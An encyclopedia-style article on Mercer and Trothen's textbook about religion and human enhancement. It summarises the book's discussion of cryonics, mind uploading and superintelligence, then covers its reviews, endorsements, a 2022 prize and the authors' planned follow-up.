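Cryonics is the first of the book's "special topics", in a chapter subtitled "Buried, Burned, or … Frozen". Cryonics customers are legally dead, so reviving them would mean reversing both the cause of death and the damage from freezing.

Mercer had already compared cryonics with Christian resurrection in a separate article, *Resurrection of the Body and Cryonics* (2017). Mercer concedes that mainstream science doesn't accept cryonics, but thinks it is a useful thought experiment even if nobody is ever revived. Doctors would probably use robotics, tissue regeneration and other technologies to restore a revived patient in an improved state. Like resurrection, this would involve a physical body, a radical transformation and the continued identity of the person, so Mercer concludes that cryonics can be a technological expression of resurrection.

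The comparison is a good reply to the common idea that cryonics is alien to Christianity, particularly for Christians who think salvation involves the body. But it leaves out much of the Christian belief, in which God raises the dead and they do not die again. A cryonics patient would depend on engineers and could still die in an accident, like Lazarus, whom Jesus brought back to an ordinary mortal life.

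### Mind uploading

Someone who uploads a mind gives up the original body altogether. Herzfeld observes that uploading assumes the self is essentially a pattern. If so, a computer with the right pattern would contain the person. Lemke discusses two philosophical puzzles that bear on this.

One puzzle is the ship of Theseus, which comes from Plutarch. If shipwrights replace a ship's planks one at a time, at what point does it become a different ship? The same question arises for someone whose doctors replace their brain cells with artificial ones over many years. Lemke says the body replaces all its cells every seven years, but this is a myth, and most neurons in the cerebral cortex last a lifetime. People do survive a great deal of gradual change, which is why gradual replacement seems less frightening than a scan, but ordinary life doesn't show that they would survive the replacement of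 their whole brain.

The other puzzle is the duplication objection to uploading. Suppose a machine scans my brain without harming it and starts a perfect copy in a computer. The copy remembers my childhood and believes that it is me, but I am still alive in my own body. We are alike in every mental respect, but there are two of us, so we can't be the same person. If someone then kills me, the copy doesn't change, and it is hard to see how my death could turn it into me. On this argument, uploading would not save my life, though it would give my family someone very like me.

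Lemke credits this objection to John Locke, which is misleading. Locke thought that a person continues wherever the same consciousness continues, even in another body, which is closer to a defense of uploading. In his example, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body with the prince's memories, and the result is the same person as the prince. Locke did also write that one thing can't have two beginnings of existence, and an opponent of uploading could start from there. But philosophers usually credit the modern objection to Bernard Williams, who used it in the 1950s against theories like Locke's. Williams imagined a man who wakes up with the memories of Guy Fawkes. If the memories make him Fawkes, then his brother would also be Fawkes if he woke up with them, but Fawkes can't be two men.

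A defender of uploading can reply that survival doesn't require strict identity, and that a good enough copy gives people most of what they want from survival. This is a respectable position, but it offers less than immortality. Dzugan reports in Reading Religion that Mercer and Trothen also briefly criticize transhumanism in this chapter, drawing on feminist posthumanists and grassroots enhancement communities, among others.

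### Superintelligence

Mercer and Trothen distinguish weak artificial intelligence (AI), which performs particular tasks, from strong AI, which would match human beings in every area and which they also call "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Superintelligence is the level beyond AGI.

The philosopher John Searle meant something different by "strong AI" when he introduced the term in 1980. He used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. A machine might perform as well as people, and so be strong in Mercer and Trothen's sense, without being strong in Searle's. This difference matters for religion. If the machine has no experiences, it is a very powerful tool, and believers can judge it by its uses. If it has experiences, they have to ask whether it has a soul, whether it bears God's image, and whether it could be reborn.

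The Singularity is the time when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and changes human life irreversibly. The usual argument for expecting it goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. If people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better one, and so on. Intelligence would then increase very fast. But the argument assumes that improvements don't get harder to find faster than the machines get smarter. If they do, progress could level off.

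There was little direct evidence on this when the book came out in 2021. AI now does a good deal of AI research, but that alone doesn't settle the question, because a laboratory can automate many of its short tasks and still have to wait for the remaining work.

For religious readers, the most obvious question is whether building a superintelligence would mean building a god. Mercer and Trothen suggest that a superintelligence might be present everywhere, much like the cloud, and they describe a kind of "technological divinity" (p. 188). With enough reach over the world's networks, it might also seem all-knowing and all-powerful. A monotheist can readily answer that the machine, however clever, would be a created thing that depended on electricity and chips, so worshipping it would be idolatry. That wouldn't make the machine any less dangerous, and some people might worship it anyway.

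The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the religious side of the Singularity more explicit. He divides history into six epochs, the first four being physics and chemistry, DNA, brains and technology. In the fifth, technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the "dumb matter" of the universe, which then wakes up. This is nearly the reverse of the pantheism that Mercer and Trothen describe in chapter 3, though the two sound alike. Pantheists believe that the universe is already divine and that people have to wake up to it, whereas Kurzweil thinks the universe has no mind until people and their machines supply one, which gives engineers a role close to God's in Genesis.

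Genesis also contains the best-known warning against such ambitions. In the story of the Tower of Babel, people use technology to build a tower to heaven, and God confuses their language and scatters them. Mercer and Trothen discuss the story in connection with cognitive and moral enhancement, and read it as directed especially at those with the most social and economic power. Lemke contrasts it with the first chapter of Genesis, where God gives human beings dominion over the earth. Believers who accept both passages have to decide whether creating superintelligence is more like building the tower or exercising dominion, and neither passage contains a clear boundary between dominion and playing God.

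Mercer and Trothen also think the doctrine of sin is useful for thinking about AI. If people tend to be self-serving, the machines they build may serve their builders' interests. They point out that very few programmers at leading technology companies are people of color, and they expect AI to amplify any racial attitudes built into it. Their remedy, co-design, could help with a biased hiring program, because marginalized people can recognize its effects. It is less clear that co-design would help with a machine far more intelligent than any of its designers, because the difficulty would be getting it to follow anyone's values at all.

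In their final chapter, Mercer and Trothen write that from about 2010, writers on the Christian far right began to connect transhumanism with the Antichrist and the enslavement of humanity. Many Christians who hold this view are premillennialists, who believe that the world is too evil to reform and that only God's supernatural intervention will put it right. Liberal Christians, who expect God to work through human progress, could see a benevolent AI as part of that work. Mercer and Trothen admit that wars, pandemics and climate change have made this optimism harder to sustain.

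AI enthusiasts may have a faith of their own. Mercer and Trothen propose to study transhumanism, and religious groups that embrace advanced AI, with the methods scholars use for new religions, according to a summary of *"New" New Religious Movements*, their book under contract with Cambridge University Press. In the textbook, they mostly ask how existing religions will respond to these technologies, but some responses may come from religions that the technologies have helped to create.

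## How did reviewers, prize judges and teachers receive it?

At least twelve reviews and short notices of the book appeared between 2021 and 2025. Most reviewers liked it and thought it would work well in a classroom. David Winyard thought it failed as an account of religion, and Melanie Dzugan, who recommended it, thought it left out much of religion's social and political side.

### The endorsements

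Palgrave Macmillan also prints sixteen endorsements. Publishers usually ask for these before a book comes out and print the ones that will help sell it. One endorser, J. Jeanine Thweatt, calls the book *Religion and the Future* and gives it a different subtitle, presumably because the manuscript still had a working title.

Some of the endorsers also have ties to the book or its authors. They include Micah Redding and Lincoln Cannon, founders of the Christian and Mormon transhumanist associations. Redding praises the authors' "intimate familiarity" with the movements they describe. Mercer advises Redding's association, and Trothen is a member. The social epistemologist Steve Fuller edits a Palgrave book series with Mercer. These ties are a reason to give the endorsements less weight than the reviews, though they aren't improper, and in such a small field it would be hard to find sixteen qualified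 people who didn't know the authors.

Not all the endorsers are enthusiastic about enhancement. The ethicist Brent Waters, whom Mercer and Trothen cite for a cautious approach to technology, writes that this is the first comprehensive overview of the subject. The environmental writer Bill McKibben contributes one sentence about the need to analyze such questions early and doesn't mention the book. Fuller writes that the book will help theology "make a smooth transition into the transhuman future". That assumes theology ought to make the transition, which fits poorly with the publisher's promise of a book without bias.

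### The reviews

Des Hewitt wrote one of the first reviews, the seven-page "Enhancing Human Existence", which appears in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective's *Site Bibliography* for 2021. David Bellin reviewed the book for *Computing Reviews* that December. In 2022, Singler (2022) reviewed it in the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion*, Winyard in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*, Luis Torró Ferrero in *Reviews in Science, Religion and Theology*, and John Mauger in *Nova Religio*, a journal about new religions. Later reviews came from Steve Lemke in *Catholic Books Review*, Cootsona (2023) in the *Journal for the Study of Religion, Nature and Culture*, and Dzugan in January 2024. Two-page notices also appeared in *Theology* (2022), *Science & Christian Belief* (2023) and *Theology and Science* (2025).

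Palgrave's publicity quotes praise from Bellin, Singler, Torró Ferrero, Mauger and Cootsona. This is some evidence that the book was well received, but a publisher has no reason to quote criticism, so the excerpts don't show whether they also had reservations.

### Clarity and range

Reviewers agree most that the book is a useful introduction. In the excerpts Palgrave chose, Bellin says it does "admirably" what an introductory text should do and knows of no other introduction of its kind. Torró Ferrero finds it broad, understandable and accessible. In a later set of the publisher's excerpts, Cootsona calls Mercer and Trothen's knowledge "encyclopaedic" and the book "a great text for teaching", but the writing only "generally good".

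Lemke goes further and says that anyone can read and understand the book. But Lemke misreads "precautionary" and "proactionary", which is slight evidence against this, and a teacher would probably do well to spend a few minutes on the two words.

Dzugan says the most about what would help students: examples that range from aliens to sex robots, an amount of detail that isn't overwhelming, and a focus on the best-known figures, such as Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom among the transhumanists and Ted Peters among the theologians. Dzugan finds the ethics chapter especially helpful.

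In the publisher's excerpt, Mauger says that Mercer and Trothen write as educators in religion and ethics, not as scientists, but "appear fluent" in the technologies. That seems about right. Their mistake about electroencephalography shows that their fluency has limits, but few of the religious and ethical arguments depend on such technical details.

### Optimistic, sceptical or fatalistic?

Reviewers disagree about the book's attitude to technology. Dzugan finds the tone "technologically optimistic" and approves of it as a corrective for readers who think the possibilities of enhancement are exaggerated or evil. Singler, in the publisher's excerpt, finds "a healthy scepticism" and enthusiasm for gadgets. Winyard thinks the book assumes that technological progress will bring "an oppressive loss of control".

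Singler reviewed the book together with *Spirit Tech*, by Wesley Wildman and Kate Stockly, who promise a "brave new world of consciousness hacking" in their subtitle. Singler is presumably comparing the two books when she calls Mercer and Trothen's "more likely to prove a valuable resource". Their book could easily seem sceptical beside *Spirit Tech* and still strike Dzugan as optimistic.

Winyard's complaint is about whether people can refuse a technology, which is separate from whether it will do them good. Chapter 3 gives Winyard some support, since Mercer and Trothen think some degree of radical enhancement is almost certain. Lemke also had the impression that they regard the technological future as practically inevitable. But in the same passage of Chapter 3, Mercer and Trothen say that the religions will have the opportunity to assess and influence what happens. They also urge believers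 to get involved early, which would make little sense if they thought nobody had any control.

Winyard compares enhancement with nuclear weapons. After Hiroshima, books and films such as *Fail-Safe* left little room for hope, but in 1964 *Dr. Strangelove* treated the bomb as a farce, and people adapted. Winyard expects them to adapt to new technologies too, and suggests they may simply reject any that threaten what they value. The example doesn't support the idea that people will reject such technologies, because the nuclear powers kept the bomb and everyone else adapted to a weapon that many of them would have preferred not to exist. This is rather like the loss of control that Winyard objects to. Mercer and Trothen also discuss nuclear fission, noting that it produced both electricity for homes and a means of ending civilization. They leave open whether people will manage enhancement better.

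### Winyard's case against the book

Winyard, who teaches engineering at Grace College and Seminary, an evangelical institution in Indiana, begins by objecting on theological grounds to the thesis that religions will die out or thrive depending on how they respond to enhancement. Winyard asks how a technology could determine whether the church thrives if the Holy Spirit is at work in it, and says that Mercer and Trothen offer no direct doctrinal evidence that technology is even a substantial threat to belief. In Winyard's view, they look at religion only from the outside, as scholars at secular universities often do, and treat a religion's god or gods as secondary.

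This is an odd description of the authors and of chapter 3. Trothen is an ordained minister in the United Church of Canada, according to the biography with Mercer and Trothen's later work, and the chapter is largely about doctrine. But the theological objection doesn't depend on who the authors are. A Christian who trusts God to preserve the church has a reason to reject the strong thesis, and Mercer and Trothen don't give that reader an argument for it. Their milder claim, that society's welfare depends partly on how religions respond, is compatible with that trust.

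Winyard then criticizes how little space the religions get. Of Chapter 3's 24 pages, five define transhumanism and the posthuman and the last lists discussion questions, which leaves 18 for the world's major religions. Winyard calls the results "thin and disappointing caricatures" of beliefs that most of humanity holds dear. The religions actually get fewer than 18 pages in the chapter, because those pages also cover the liberal-conservative continuum, the two transhumanist associations and the models of religion and science, but the count omits the religious discussions in later chapters.

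Mercer and Trothen had answered part of this complaint in advance. They describe their themes as "illustrative, not exhaustive", warn that their generalizations don't apply to every strand of a religion, and encourage students to read further. These caveats are a good defense of the book's scope, since an introduction to enhancement can't also be a full introduction to the world's religions. They are weaker against the charge of caricature, because a student who remembers only the pantheism will still misunderstand many Hindus.

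Winyard also calls the continuum "ill-conceived" and circular. On this reading, Mercer and Trothen say that some people will resist enhancement because of unspecified convictions that make them resistant. The criticism is only partly fair, because Mercer and Trothen do specify some of the convictions, such as beliefs about human sinfulness and about where God acts. These beliefs could explain an attitude to brain implants even though they are not about implants.

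But the continuum also defines conservatives as "traditionalist" and "dogmatic" and liberals as "revisionist". If being conservative means being slow to change one's beliefs, saying that conservatives will be slow to change their beliefs about enhancement explains very little. Winyard also makes the good historical point that conservatives have sometimes driven change themselves, giving up stability to protect something they valued more. Mercer and Trothen allow for surprising alliances, but a scale from more to less open can't be used to predict when a conservative will become a revolutionary.

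Winyard's best objection is that the book never defines the criteria by which believers in each tradition would judge an enhancement. Calling the themes illustrative doesn't answer this, because even one illustrative theme could include a test. The book does offer a few starting points. A church committee could use the conditions that Mercer and Trothen attach to Philip Hefner's idea of "created co-creators", which include humility and discerning God's will together, but two committees could sincerely apply them to the same brain implant and disagree. These conditions also come from Christian theology, and the book has nothing as definite for a Jain or a Sikh.

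To answer the discussion questions as a Buddhist or a Muslim would, students need to know what counts as a good reason in that tradition, even if Mercer and Trothen want them to reach their own conclusions. The ethics chapter supplies general frames such as choice and justice, which help with the ethical part of the questions but not much with the religious part.

Winyard concludes that the book may be useful in Mercer and Trothen's own teaching but is unsuitable for other audiences. Lemke, who teaches at New Orleans Baptist Theological Seminary, calls it "crucially important" and says every thinking Christian should read it. Both reviewers work at conservative evangelical institutions, so their place on the continuum doesn't explain why they disagree about the book.

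### Dzugan's case: religion as more than belief

Dzugan, a doctoral candidate in theology at Fuller Theological Seminary when the review appeared, thinks the authors concentrate on theological concepts and neglect religions as communities with histories, institutions and politics. This is nearly the opposite of Winyard's criticism that they neglect what believers believe. Chapter 3 fits Dzugan's description better, since it has a good deal about the soul and very little about how a church or a mosque makes a decision.

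Dzugan credits the book with insisting that moral reasoning takes place in an unjust society, but regrets that it doesn't apply this insight to religion itself. For example, Mercer and Trothen quote James Hughes on several pages without explaining how his Buddhism affects his transhumanism or defining the "democratic transhumanism" he founded. Democratic transhumanism holds that governments should make enhancements safe and available to everyone. It responds directly to the fear that only the rich will benefit, so the omission weakens the book's discussion of justice as well as its discussion of Buddhism. Dzugan also wants to know how the Mormon Transhumanist Association promotes its agenda in public, not only what its members affirm.

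The book includes some politics. Mercer and Trothen mention a small transhumanist political party in the United States, observe that white men from Europe and America have largely led the transhumanist movement, and say that theologians and ordinary believers should speak up in public debate. But most of this concerns the politics of transhumanism, and a student would not learn how any religious body has tried to influence policy.

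Dzugan also worries about a recurring phrase in the book, "if religions survive". Undergraduates may already assume that religion is outdated, nearly irrelevant and mostly a matter of holding certain beliefs, and the phrase could confirm those assumptions. Mercer and Trothen clearly don't intend this, since they wrote the book to bring religious people into the debate. But the phrase follows naturally from their thesis, and a student who skims will probably notice the "if" more than the argument around it. Dzugan and Winyard both dislike treating the survival of religion as an open question, Winyard on the grounds that God has settled it and Dzugan because of what students will infer.

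### The 2022 book prize

The International Society for Science and Religion (ISSR) gave the book one of its three book prizes for 2022, in the category for professionals and educators. The society intends this category for readers such as ministers and school teachers, for whom Winyard thought the book unsuitable. The academic prize went to Shoaib Ahmed Malik's *Islam and Evolution*, and the prize for general readers to John Lardas Modern's *Neuromatic*, a history of religion and the brain. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the prizes, which were £500 per book, shared between any co-authors.

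In its call for nominations, ISSR said it understood "religion" broadly and wanted excellence in both content and communication. It hoped to reward books that made a major contribution to the field, especially those that might take it in new directions. Books from 2020 and 2021 were eligible, except edited collections and books with more than two authors. Authors and publishers could nominate their own books.

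A panel appointed by the society judged the prize, according to the announcement at Queen's University, where Trothen teaches. The announcement describes the book in words close to the publisher's and doesn't explain why the panel chose it. The prize is better evidence than an endorsement, because the judges had other books to compare it with. But it doesn't show whether they considered the treatment of the religions adequate or thought the book's clarity and novelty mattered more.

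### In the classroom

No public syllabus seems to assign the book, and no instructor seems to have published an account of teaching with it. Teachers may still be using it, since many universities keep their syllabuses on internal systems. The available evidence about teaching comes from reviewers, who read the book but did not watch students use it. Randall Reed, who endorsed the book, predicted that it might become the new standard for introductory classes in religion and theology, but there is no good way to check whether it has.

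That spring, Sarbacker (2021) taught *Human Technological Enhancement*, a course at Oregon State University with no prerequisites. It covered much of the same material as the book, including therapy and enhancement, psychedelics, mind uploading and transhumanism. The course began on April 1, about five weeks after the paperback came out, so there was probably too little time to adopt it. Sarbacker instead assembled readings from encyclopedias, handbooks and collections, which a single introductory textbook would have made much easier. The readings included Ron Cole-Turner's chapter on spiritual enhancement from Mercer and Trothen's first collection, and a piece by Trothen for the week on performance enhancement in sport.

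The book wouldn't have covered the whole course. Sarbacker asked students how virtual reality is changing religious communities and what political issues surround the religious use of psychedelics. Students also had to use a wellness or mindfulness app for 15 minutes a day, five days a week, and keep a journal about it. The book is mainly about religious concepts, so a teacher with these interests would have to supplement it, as Dzugan warned.

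### The next book

Mercer and Trothen have planned a Cambridge book tentatively titled *Transhumanism and Faith: Religion and Technology Remaking Each Other*. In a summary for the organization AI and Faith that refers to work from 2026, they still describe the book as forthcoming and give no publication date.

Transhumanism has some features that scholars look for in new religious movements such as the Unification Church or Hare Krishna, including influential "prophets", manifestos used somewhat like sacred texts, and a story about how people can overcome death. But it lacks a central authority and firm boundaries, and it is aligned with mainstream science. Mercer and Trothen conclude that it is a kind of faith but probably not, at least for now, an organized new religion.

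Some smaller groups are better candidates. Mercer and Trothen list the two transhumanist associations from the textbook, the Turing Church, the Church of Perpetual Life and the Church of Molt, which is for AI systems and not for humans. They think such groups may grow into recognizable religions, older religions may absorb transhumanist ideas, or many people may come to revere technology without calling it religion. They also consider religions that enhanced humans or AI systems might found, and expect some combination of all these.

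The new book should have more on rituals, leaders and communities, some of which Dzugan found lacking in the textbook. There is no sign that the reviews prompted it. Mercer and Trothen would have had good reason to study transhumanist organizations anyway, since they had predicted in chapter 3 of the textbook that such groups would soon emerge in various religions. Christianity will again get particular attention, this time because of its influence in North America.
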